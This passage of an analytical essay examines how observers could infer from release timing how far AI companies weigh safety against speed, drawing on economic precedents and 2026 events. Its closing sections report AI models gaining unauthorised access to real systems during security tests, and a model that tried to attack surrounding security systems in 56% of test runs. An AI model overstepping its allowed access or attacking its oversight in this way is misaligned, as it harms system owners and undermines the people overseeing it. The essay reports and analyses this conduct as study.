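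Independence is a strong assumption too. Rust assumed that, given a bus's mileage, the hidden costs in one month were independent of those in the month before. When he tested this, he found no strong evidence against it for one group of similar buses, but strong evidence against it for the others. At an AI company, the same impatient manager may have caused three early releases in a row. The observer should then count them as closer to one piece of evidence than three.

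### What the choices can identify

The logit rule depends on λB, C and s only through the fraction (λB − C)/s. Doubling all three leaves the fraction unchanged, so the choices can reveal how the company trades harm to others against its own gain, but not how much it cares about either. In statistical terms, only the ratio is identified, not the absolute values. Two companies could therefore leave identical records even if the managers of one cared far more about both harm and gain.

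The observer can get a result in dollars only by supplying a dollar figure. Rust's estimates came out in arbitrary units, with a new engine costing 11.7 of them. But Zurcher had given him the actual average cost for the newer buses, $9,499, which let him convert the other estimates to dollars. He concluded that Zurcher expected a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine to cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine. In a release decision, the corresponding figure is the cost of waiting, but the company is not billed for it.

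The weight also depends on the assumed size of the harm. If the disaster would cost $40 billion instead of $20 billion, each week avoids twice as much harm and the limits on λ halve, to 0.42 and 0.75. The product of the weight and the harm stays the same, so on either figure the company behaved as if the disaster would cost it between $16.7 billion and $30 billion. Observers who disagree about how bad a disaster would be can still agree on that range. Two companies' weights are comparable only if they were calculated using the same harm.

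The company's patience can also distort the calculated weight. Rust could not estimate how much Zurcher cared about future costs, because caring less about the future delays a replacement in much the same way as a higher engine price. A company that releases a model usually gains within months, while some of the harm might come years later. If the harm comes after five years and the company discounts the future at 15% a year, it counts each dollar of harm as about fifty cents today. It would then act as though its weight were 0.5, even if it valued other people's losses as highly as its own.

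Computer scientists have met the same difficulties in a more general form. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make a given behaviour optimal and found that there are usually many. A reward of zero for everything is always among them, because it makes every action equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out this zero reward.

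A release after six weeks could also come from a company that cared about neither its sales nor harm to others and chose the date on a whim. Observers can dismiss that explanation because AI companies plainly want revenue. Setting the value of a dollar of revenue at one then leaves a single number to find.

The weight could still be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.5. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. In the example, a rule of this kind picks a weight of about 1.07, at which releasing after six weeks is $43 million better than releasing after either five or seven. This is a sensible way to choose a single number if one is needed, but 1.07 is no better supported than 0.9 or 1.4, so the range reflects the evidence more accurately.

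Observing the same chooser in different circumstances is a better way to narrow the range for λ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, if a chooser's decisions are random in a particular, logit-like way, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different known discount rates. In the example, suppose a rival's delay lowers the cost of waiting to $120 million when another week of testing would avoid $100 million of harm. The break-even weight is then 1.2, so testing would put λ between 1.2 and 1.5, and releasing would put it between 0.83 and 1.2.

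This works only if the weight stayed the same while the costs changed. A record in which the costs never change is of little use for predicting decisions at other costs. Rust compared two models of Zurcher's decisions, one in which he planned ahead and one in which he considered only the current month. Both predicted the same number of replacements at the price he paid for engines, but very different numbers at other prices. Similarly, two estimates of λ might lead to the same predictions for every release a company has made but different predictions for what it would do after a rival's launch.

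### Which decisions are most informative

In the table of five choices, the refusal of the $60 million week barely changed the odds, since companies with weights of 1 and 0.5 would both have refused it. The $180 million and $240 million weeks changed the odds most because their break-even weights, 0.83 and 0.63, lie between the two candidates, so one company would probably have tested and the other would probably have released. An observer needs choices with break-even weights between two candidates to tell them apart, and choices that the company found nearly balanced to measure its weight closely.

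The earlier point that a choice between two nearly equal options reveals little applies when the cost and the harm are both small. A week that costs $5 million and avoids $6 million of harm has the same break-even weight as one that costs $150 million and avoids $180 million. But with a noise scale of $50 million, the company's choice about the $5 million week is close to a coin toss whether its weight is 1 or 0.5. A choice is informative when the harm and the cost are both large and nearly cancel out at the company's own weight.

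*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) made this precise for yes-or-no decisions, using a framework called inverse decision theory. Its running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can make the mistake of treating someone who is not having one, or of not treating someone who is. Only the relative size of the losses from these two mistakes affects the decisions, so Laidlaw and Russell scale the losses to add up to one and write c for the loss from needless treatment. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows the probabilities can therefore estimate c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat patients.

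The release decision has the same structure if the company asks each week whether another week of testing would prevent a disaster. In the example, the probability that it would is 1.6% for the fifth week, 0.9% for the sixth and 0.5% for the seventh. The company tests when this probability is at least C/(λH), where H is the size of the harm. If the weight λ is 1, this threshold is $150 million divided by $20 billion, or 0.75%. The company tested for the sixth week but not the seventh, so its threshold is between 0.5% and 0.9%, which gives the same limits on λ as before.

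Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions are enough. To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, an observer needs

log(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely the decisions cluster around the threshold. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose the true threshold is 0.75% and the company's decisions are spread evenly over probabilities from zero to 2%. The formula then asks for 74 decisions to estimate the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, which would put the estimate of λ between 0.88 and 1.15. If the decisions are spread evenly from zero to 10%, it asks for 369, because fewer of them are close.

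Seventy-four weekly choices is about as many as a company makes while testing a dozen models for six weeks each. Such a record is feasible to collect, but most companies will have different leaders, rivals and finances by the time they complete it.

An observer cannot calculate the weight from decisions made with no uncertainty, however many there are. A doctor who knew exactly who was having a heart attack would treat all of those patients and nobody else, however much or little she minded needless treatment. Similarly, a company that cancels a model after it has helped a tester build a working weapon shows only that its weight, λ, is not extremely low. Such cases make headlines but are among the least useful for estimating λ. An observer learns more when a model's test results are ambiguous and the company is under commercial pressure to release it.

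The theorem assumes that the chooser never makes a mistake, a standard no company could meet. Laidlaw and Russell show that if we instead assume only that the company always comes within a small margin of its best result, much as Varian proposed for firms in general, even an unlimited number of decisions would not determine the threshold. A company with a weight of 1 that always released slightly too early, with little harm to its own aims, would be indistinguishable from a company with a lower weight that made no mistakes.

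The logit rule avoids the problem by assuming that mistakes are random and, when the options are balanced, equally likely in both directions. That is a strong assumption to make about an organisation. Laidlaw and Russell object that such rules cannot represent someone who is consistently wrong. They propose modelling a chooser who makes the best use of only some of the evidence. In their example, a doctor might consider only blood pressure and heart rate. An AI company might similarly act on its automated test scores and ignore written warnings from outside testers.

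If the observer knows which evidence the company ignores, the calculation needs about as many decisions as before, provided the company itself considers enough of them close. If the observer must also infer what the company ignores, the number of decisions proven to be enough eventually grows with the square of the precision, so halving the error quadruples it. The results also assume that the observer knows the probabilities involved and that the company weighs outcomes by their expected loss. The first assumption is harder for an outsider to meet, because the company's estimate of the danger may differ from everyone else's.

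### Estimating the cost of waiting

The calculations so far assume a cost of $150 million a week. An outsider has to estimate this cost, and λ is proportional to the estimate. If the true cost was twice as high, the limits on the weight are twice as high too.

In June 2026, when the US government was restricting access to new models, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that delaying a release is expensive (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said a company recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release when the model is broadly available. After that, better models appear, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which the company can recover its costs.

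An observer can estimate how much money a company loses by delaying a release. Suppose the company expects a new model to earn $3 billion more than it costs to run, spread evenly over the twenty weeks before rivals match it. If rivals will match it on the same date no matter when it comes out, each week of delay loses the company one-twentieth of that total, or $150 million.

This calculation assumes that rivals catch up on the same date whenever the company releases. If they instead need to study the public model before they can start catching up, a delay postpones the company's twenty-week lead without shortening it, and the company loses only the interest on its earnings. At 10% a year, a week's interest on $3 billion is about $6 million. The six-week release in the example would then imply a weight between roughly 0.03 and 0.06, and a company that had looked fairly conscientious would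 look almost indifferent to harm.

The evidence mostly supports Ball's version. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026. Neither company could have built its model by studying the other's in that time, so work on both models was clearly under way before either release. Copying may still speed up slower competitors, in which case the true figure lies between the two estimates but closer to the higher one.

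Falling prices provide a rough check. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of any given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, or a little over 4% a week. If a model's earnings shrink at the same rate from the day it is ready, whether or not it is on sale, each week of delay costs about 4% of its lifetime earnings, or $130 million out of $3 billion. This probably overstates the loss, because the company's own computing costs are falling too and customers use more of a service as it gets cheaper.

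These methods count the sales lost on a single model, but the company may also lose customers who would have stayed for the next one. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. Most of that revenue depends on usage, and much of it is not under long-term contracts, so customers can leave quickly.

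Growth that fast is nearly 5% a week. If delaying one model set all of Anthropic's growth back by a week, its revenue would be nearly 5% lower from then on, a loss of about $800 million in a single quarter. That is an extreme assumption, since one model seldom drives all of a company's growth, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in that quarter. The loss would also be smaller than the missing revenue, because the company would save the cost of serving the missing customers. But managers who believe something like this will put the cost of a week's delay far higher than an outsider who counts lost sales.

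A delay that someone else imposes could provide more direct evidence of what waiting costs. Companies tend to choose delays that cost them little, so those delays are a poor guide to what others would cost. One example is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government's order in June (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic restored access around 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted its controls (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). Anthropic had not chosen the date to suit its sales, and customers who pay by use would have shown their reaction within days.

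An observer who had Anthropic's weekly revenue for May to August could compare those two and a half weeks with the trend before and after. The quarterly totals are too coarse for this. Anthropic's prospectus warns that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the warning doesn't measure the loss. Even the weekly figures would need adjusting, since withdrawing a model that customers already rely on is more disruptive than launching one late. Some customers may also have left for fear of another ban, and an ordinary delay for testing would not have that effect.

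Whichever method they use, the observer should try to estimate the losses the company expected when it decided. A company that thought a rival was about to launch expected to lose a lot by waiting, even if the rival then took another three months. Board papers or sales forecasts would show what the company expected, but outsiders rarely see them. Rust, however, could show Zurcher several curves for how the chance of replacing an engine rose with mileage and ask which looked like his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the curves that levelled off at about 7 or 8% a month, and Rust used his answer to discard models that the data alone could not exclude.

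Without that kind of help, the observer should give the weight as a range that reflects the uncertainty about the cost. If they know only that a week of waiting cost the company between $75 million and $300 million, the six-week release implies a λ between 0.42 and 3. A comparison between companies can be more certain. If two companies of similar size were selling to the same customers in the same month, a mistake about the cost of waiting will probably change both estimates by a similar factor, so the observer may be able to tell which company has the higher weight without knowing either weight.

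## Earlier uses of the method on regulators and industries

Economists inferred the priorities of public agencies from their decisions long before anyone tried this with AI companies. Agencies should be easier to study than companies because they make similar decisions for years and must keep records of them. Even so, the inferred weights often differed greatly from one group of people to another, and politics sometimes explained the decisions better than risk did.

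### Roads and railways

In 1965, according to Econlib, one of Daniel McFadden's graduate students at Berkeley asked him for help with a thesis on where California's highway department put its freeways. Economists had tools for studying goods that people buy in any amount, such as sugar, but not for choices between separate options, such as freeway routes. McFadden had a solution by 1968 and set out the theory in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975). He used the outcomes of an organisation's decisions to infer a rule that it behaved as if it followed. In a second article of the same title (1976), he applied this method to the department's route choices. He tested what kind of cost-benefit calculation fitted those choices, how much a road's indirect costs and benefits counted, and whether politics influenced the routes.

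Norway's regional road officials rank the projects in each county, which is more informative than a single choice because it also shows the order of the losing projects. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, found that costs and benefits had a small but statistically detectable effect on these rankings. The officials gave more weight to cost than to benefit, and they preferred small projects to large ones with the same ratio of benefit to cost. An observer could calculate an exchange rate between costs and benefits from such rankings, but it would explain little about how the projects were ranked.

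In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) compared the planned network for California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008, with other possible designs. They concluded that the planners strongly preferred designs that won political support. They first had to estimate how much expected economic gains swayed voters. People were more likely to support the railway if it would benefit their own area, so a planner who wanted votes and one who wanted economic gains would have favoured many of the same routes.

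### Pesticides

The closest precedent for a safety weight comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits for each crop when it reviews whether farmers may keep using it. Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, collected the agency's 245 decisions from 1975 to 1989 on food-crop pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA banned the use in 96 of them. For each decision, they recorded the agency's own estimates of the cancer risk to people who sprayed the pesticide, people who mixed it and people who ate the food. They also recorded what growers would lose in the first year after a ban, which ranged from almost nothing to $227 million.

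They then fitted a model much like the logit rule to the 242 decisions with complete information on public comments. They divided the effect of one more cancer case by the effect of one more dollar of growers' losses to estimate the dollar value the EPA implicitly placed on preventing a case. The result was $35 million in 1986 dollars for people who sprayed pesticides and $60,000, nearly 600 times less, for people who ate the food. An observer who put the harm of a cancer case at $5 million would calculate weights of 7 for the first group and about 0.01 for the second. These differ somewhat from the safety weights used for companies, because the EPA was giving up the growers' money rather than its own.

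Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about the sprayers because they were a small, identifiable group at high individual risk. The median lifetime risk from one pesticide on one crop was one in 100,000 for a sprayer and 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. Officials may also have distrusted the consumer estimates, which typically assumed that growers used the pesticide on every acre of the crop and left the maximum legal residue on all of it. If so, the EPA may have valued everyone's health more equally than one would infer from the prices.

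The $35 million estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is $19.5 million, so the usual range of two standard errors either side runs from about zero to nearly $75 million. The calculation also assumes that 10,000 people sprayed each pesticide on each crop, although Cropper and colleagues say the number might be anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand. With 2,000 sprayers, the same decisions would imply a price of about $178 million.

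The 242 decisions are also less evidence than they seem, because they concern only 18 pesticides, and for 13 of those the EPA made the same final decision on every crop. For example, it banned the soil fumigant EDB for all 18 of its uses and allowed benomyl for all 26. If officials made one judgement about each chemical, the sample is closer to 18 decisions than 242. Nearly half of the decisions also lacked estimates of the risk to sprayers.

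The EPA was much more likely to ban a pesticide if environmental groups had commented on the case, and less likely if growers or academics had. But adding these comments to the model hardly changed the price per cancer case, so interest groups seem to have influenced decisions without changing how the agency weighed cancer cases against money. Some of this apparent influence may reflect the risks themselves, since environmental groups commented more often when a pesticide endangered marine life. Cropper and colleagues could not estimate the manufacturers' influence because manufacturers commented on virtually every case, leaving almost no cases without their comments for comparison.

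It is less clear whether the agency's leadership mattered. Anne Burford, who ran the EPA in the early 1980s, was regarded by environmentalists as hostile, and no environmental group commented on a case while she was in charge. Cropper and colleagues conclude that her tenure made bans less likely, but their estimate of its direct effect was not statistically significant.

The EPA may not have kept placing such a low value on protecting consumers. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later University of Maryland thesis, covers 2,722 pesticide uses that the agency reviewed under a newer food-safety law. In these decisions, risks from food did influence the agency's measures to reduce exposure. The agency's values may have changed, but the change in the law could also explain the difference.

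### Hazardous waste

The EPA also runs Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied its decisions at 130 sites and reached a much less favourable conclusion. The risk levels regulators aimed for depended largely on political variables and on common biases in how people perceive risk. These biases included anchoring (being drawn towards a number already in mind) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). Regulators also failed to distinguish between risks to people living near a site and risks to people who might move there.

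In *How costly is "clean"?* (1999), the same two economists compared clean-up costs with the cancer cases prevented at 150 sites. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, the clean-ups cost $2.2 billion and would prevent 731 cases. The average of $3 million per case sounds plausible for a careful agency, but it doesn't reflect most of the individual decisions. The cost was over $100 million per case at 101 of the 145 sites for which the economists could calculate a figure. Those 101 sites account for at most 22 of the 731 cases, since preventing more at that cost would have exceeded the $2.2 billion total.

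Viscusi and Hamilton found that political pressure affected the cost per case most at the least efficient clean-ups. An Independent Institute review of their book mentions voter turnout, environmental groups and legislators' voting records among the influences on where the EPA directed its attention.

The law explains part of this. According to the review, the EPA had to base its decisions on the risk to an individual, regardless of how many people were exposed. In the review's example, 1,000 people at one site each face a one in 1,000 chance of cancer, 40,000 people at another each face a one in 10,000 chance, and cleaning up either site would cost $200 million. The rule puts the first site ahead, although cleaning it up would prevent one expected case and cleaning up the second would prevent four. An observer who did not know the rule would conclude that officials valued the people at the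 first site four times as highly. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton attribute the problems partly to the legislation and partly to how regulators carried it out.

In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, the reviewer Probst objected that Hamilton and Viscusi's measure of harm counted mainly cancer cases, because data on other risks were scarce. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, the main concern is often nervous system damage from lead. A clean-up that prevented such damage but no cancer would look extremely wasteful in their figures. The objection is strong for those sites, but it does not explain why political variables should predict the regulators' targets.

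Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper examined how the EPA traded cost against the permanence of a clean-up at over 100 Superfund sites. They found that it preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place, but not at any price. At larger sites it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million extra for burning. They found little evidence that the income or other social characteristics of the surrounding community affected this trade-off. So the EPA may have been fairly consistent in pursuing permanence, as the law required, even though its decisions looked erratic when measured by cancer cases.

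### Drug approval

Researchers can infer a trade-off from a rule instead of a series of decisions, as they have for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By convention, a new drug passes its trial only if a drug with no effect would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing as well. A stricter threshold would reject more ineffective drugs but also more effective ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which makes the conventional threshold too lenient for that disease.

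Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version. They scored harm per patient from zero to one (death). Approving a useless drug with side effects scored 0.07, which they took from national statistics on injuries from medical treatment. The score for rejecting a drug that works was the severity of the patient's disease, 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug was therefore about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. They also counted the harm of waiting, because every patient added to a trial delays a working drug for everybody else. Their best trial had 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

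On these figures, the conventional 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find what kind of disease the threshold would suit. Such a disease would have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, no worse than the mildest of the 25, and affect between 15,000 and 25,000 Americans.

The FDA's threshold stays the same from disease to disease, so the trade-off it implies is different for each one. Convention is a better explanation for this than preference, since Montazerhodjat and Lo note that such thresholds came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The implied trade-off for pancreatic cancer therefore doesn't show that the FDA considers it a mild disease.

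The FDA may also allow for severity in the kind of evidence it accepts. It has faster programmes for serious conditions, and some accept indirect signs that a drug works, such as a smaller tumour, in place of longer survival. Accepting evidence that is easier to obtain can have much the same effect as loosening the threshold, so an observer who looks only at the threshold may overestimate how strict the agency is with drugs for deadly diseases.

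The result also depends heavily on beliefs about how likely a drug is to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half the drugs entering these trials work. If the chance for a pancreatic cancer drug were 60%, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A regulator slightly more hopeful about new drugs would look far too strict by comparison, even with the same values.

### Airline accidents

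Airlines are a closer match for AI companies, because they are private businesses that choose how much to spend on safety beyond what regulators require. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records from 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 to test whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. She could not observe safety spending, so she compared accident rates with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Her model controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

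Rose found that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents on average. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, so the main reason can't be that some airlines have managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

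Rose found the clearest link between profit margins and accidents among smaller airlines, where a 7.6-point drop in margin was associated with roughly 17% to 24% more accidents, depending on the version of the model. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines. The accident data were too sparse to establish a difference between the two groups, but the difference was clear in records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986.

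If an observer had calculated a safety weight for one of the smaller airlines each year, the weight would have fallen after bad years and recovered after good ones, even if the managers' concern for passengers never changed. Rose gives several possible reasons. An airline short of cash may be unable to borrow for maintenance it wants to do. An airline near bankruptcy may also choose to take more risks at its passengers' expense, because limited liability means its owners would not bear the full cost of a crash. Or a good reputation may be worth less to an airline in financial trouble. Rose's data could not separate these explanations.

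Later evidence complicates the idea that airlines become more dangerous when they make less money. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by a researcher named Madsen. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. The most dangerous airlines were therefore those close to their goal, where a small saving could determine whether they met it. Madsen doubted that managers were consciously cutting safety to reach a target. If he is right, even an honest account from the managers would not have revealed the trade-off.

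### Which of these conditions AI releases meet

The four studies of safety differ in how much their authors had to work with, and AI releases compare poorly with most of them.

| Subject | Comparable decisions | Evidence on file | Known options | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides (Cropper and colleagues) | 242, on 18 pesticides | Published analyses, with gaps | Ban, restrict or allow | Mainly cancer cases |
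| Waste sites (Viscusi and Hamilton) | 130 sites | Official risk assessments | Several clean-up methods | Cancer cases, disputed |
| Drug trials (Isakov and colleagues) | One rule, 25 diseases | National health statistics | Any threshold or trial size | Death and disability |
| Airlines (Rose) | 35 airlines, up to 30 years each | Accident and financial records | Safety spending unknown | Accidents |
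| AI releases | Few per company | Company safety documents, some late or missing | Seldom known | None agreed |

AI releases most resemble the earlier cases in the number of decisions, but only if an observer combines several companies. A single company may test a dozen models before its leaders and rivals change. Combining companies gives a larger sample but requires assuming that they all put the same weight on safety relative to speed, or at least that their weights differ in some simple way. Cropper and colleagues made a similar assumption when they combined decisions from an agency that had five heads during the period they studied.

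The method requires written evidence, which AI releases provide only in part. Before its final decision on a pesticide, the EPA published an analysis of the risks and benefits and invited comments, whether it went on to ban the pesticide or keep it on the market. An AI company usually publishes its safety document after deciding to release a model, and publishes nothing about a model it quietly drops.

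Cropper and colleagues used the EPA's figures even where they thought the figures were wrong. For example, the agency calculated a pesticide's risk as if farmers would replace it with something harmless, though they would often switch to another pesticide. Correcting the estimate would have described the danger more accurately, but officials made their choice based on the original. Similarly, the test results an AI company had when it decided on a release are a better guide to what it thought it was choosing than corrected results would be.

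In 52% of the 245 pesticide decisions, the EPA allowed the use with restrictions, such as making workers wear protective clothing. Cropper and colleagues had to treat these decisions as plain approvals because the files did not contain enough data on each restriction. A limited release of an AI model poses the same problem, and outsiders seldom even know which narrower or later releases the company considered.

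The method requires an agreed measure of harm, which AI releases lack. People who disagree about how many cancers a pesticide causes can still agree to count cancers. The possible harms from an AI model include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over the model, and no official body publishes the probability of these harms for each model. Observers who agree on everything else about a release can therefore still calculate very different weights for safety against speed.

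## Telling a low weight on safety from a low estimate of risk

The calculations so far use the observer's estimate of how much harm another week of testing would avoid, but the company acts on its own estimate. In the running example, the observer's estimate implied that the company's safety weight, λ, was between 0.83 and 1.5. If the company thought the risks were half as large, it expected the sixth and seventh weeks to avoid $90 million and $50 million of harm. Waiting still costs $150 million a week, so the limits on λ double to 1.67 and 3.0.

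| The company's estimate of the risk | Lower limit on λ | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the observer's | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| The same as the observer's | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Half the observer's | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| A tenth of the observer's | 8.33 | 15.00 |

A release after six weeks is consistent with every row of the table. An observer can infer only the product of the company's safety weight and its risk estimate from the decision. Without knowing the estimate, the observer can't tell a careless company, which gives safety a low weight, from an optimistic one, which underestimates the risk. Seeing more decisions doesn't help if the company's risk estimates are always half the observer's, because every limit on the safety weight then doubles and the record fits as well as before.

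The assumed size of the disaster caused a similar problem, which an observer could avoid by using the same figure for every company. Using the same probability for every company is less reliable, because companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. The observer will mistake those disagreements for differences in how much the companies care about safety.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* (2000) that economists cannot define preferences by choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. A woman who drinks poison because she thinks it is water has not revealed a preference for poison. If we know she thought it was water, her choice is good evidence that she wanted a drink, but we can't infer both her belief and her preference from the choice alone.

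The relevant belief is how much another week would lower the risk, which can be small even when the company thinks the risk is large. If the managers put the chance of a disaster at 4% and expected a seventh week to leave it there, releasing would be their best choice whatever weight they put on safety, so the decision would set no upper limit on λ.

The observer can predict a company's next release from the product of its safety weight and its risk estimate, as long as nobody's beliefs change. If beliefs do change, two companies with the same product can behave differently. Suppose one company has a weight of 2 and estimates the risks at half the observer's figure, while another has a weight of 1 and agrees with the observer. Both release after six weeks. If an accident elsewhere then persuades the first company that the observer was right, it will test its next model of the same kind for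 a seventh week, which it now values at $200 million. The second company has nothing to revise and will release after six weeks again.

A company's decisions about its own money can also reveal its beliefs about risk. If an insurer offers to cover $1 billion of the company's own losses from a disaster, the value of the cover depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is, regardless of how much it cares about anyone else. The cover is worth about $15 million at a probability of 1.5% and about $7.5 million at 0.75%, so a company that turned it down at $10 million would be acting on a probability closer to the lower figure. Companies often pay extra to avoid a large loss, which makes real insurance decisions harder to interpret, but those decisions don't involve λ.

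### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's pause on its Astra model in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision not to pause seem to provide a natural comparison. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the "critical" cyber capability that the company could not rule out. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

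On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It admitted to "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic had published its risk report four days earlier.

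OpenAI's decision to pause and Anthropic's decision not to could come from the same weight on safety, λ. Suppose a pause would have cost either company $300 million. If OpenAI expected a pause to avoid $400 million of harm, its decision implies a λ of at least 0.75. If Anthropic expected a pause to avoid only $100 million of harm, its decision implies a λ of at most 3. Both companies could therefore have had a λ of 1, or Anthropic's could have been higher than OpenAI's.

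Anthropic may have had less to gain from a pause because its models were less dangerous than OpenAI's. Outside testers could check this by giving both companies' models the same tasks with the safeguards off. OpenAI later reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Results for Anthropic's unreleased models under the same conditions would help show whether the two companies faced the same danger.

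Anthropic's explanation, according to Axios, was that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This is plausible, because OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which its models used tools. A company that already monitored all such work would gain less by stopping to install monitors. To test the explanation, an observer would need to know when Anthropic began using each safeguard and how often evaluators could get past it.

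The companies may also have disagreed about what similar evidence meant. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) quotes Sam Altman describing "various degrees of misalignment" in what OpenAI was studying, whereas Anthropic rated its own misalignment risk as low. The best evidence of such a disagreement would be estimates that staff wrote down before the decisions. The companies' decisions would suggest different weights on safety only if they still differed after accounting for the models, safeguards and beliefs about risk. Evaluators could check for this by giving both companies the same hypothetical test results and asking in advance what they would do.

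OpenAI was also following its own framework, which Fortune (2026) reports had already committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold. The pause may therefore reflect the priorities of the people who wrote the policy as much as those of the managers who applied it. The government does not seem to have ordered the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

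The contrast shrank on 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. These pauses followed incidents Anthropic had reported around the end of July, so some were probably under way when it published its risk report. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI's comparable pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August.

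Anyone calculating weights in mid-August would therefore have recorded one company as pausing and the other as continuing, when both had stopped some of their training. The disclosure also weakens the explanation that Anthropic's safeguards were already good enough everywhere. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train. Stopping work where safeguards were missing is still consistent with the company's earlier claim.

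Both companies slowed down after alarming incidents, which suggests that they cared about safety but had underestimated the risk. This is weak evidence, because the incidents also gave them reason to worry about their reputations.

OpenAI's next decision shows why a belief about what a model can do is different from a belief about the harm it will cause. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, said that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that OpenAI would release it soon. The company had become more confident both that Astra was capable of serious attacks and that its safeguards would prevent them. In tests that tried to get round the models' cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to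 do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. An observer who followed only the capability rating would have expected a longer delay.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

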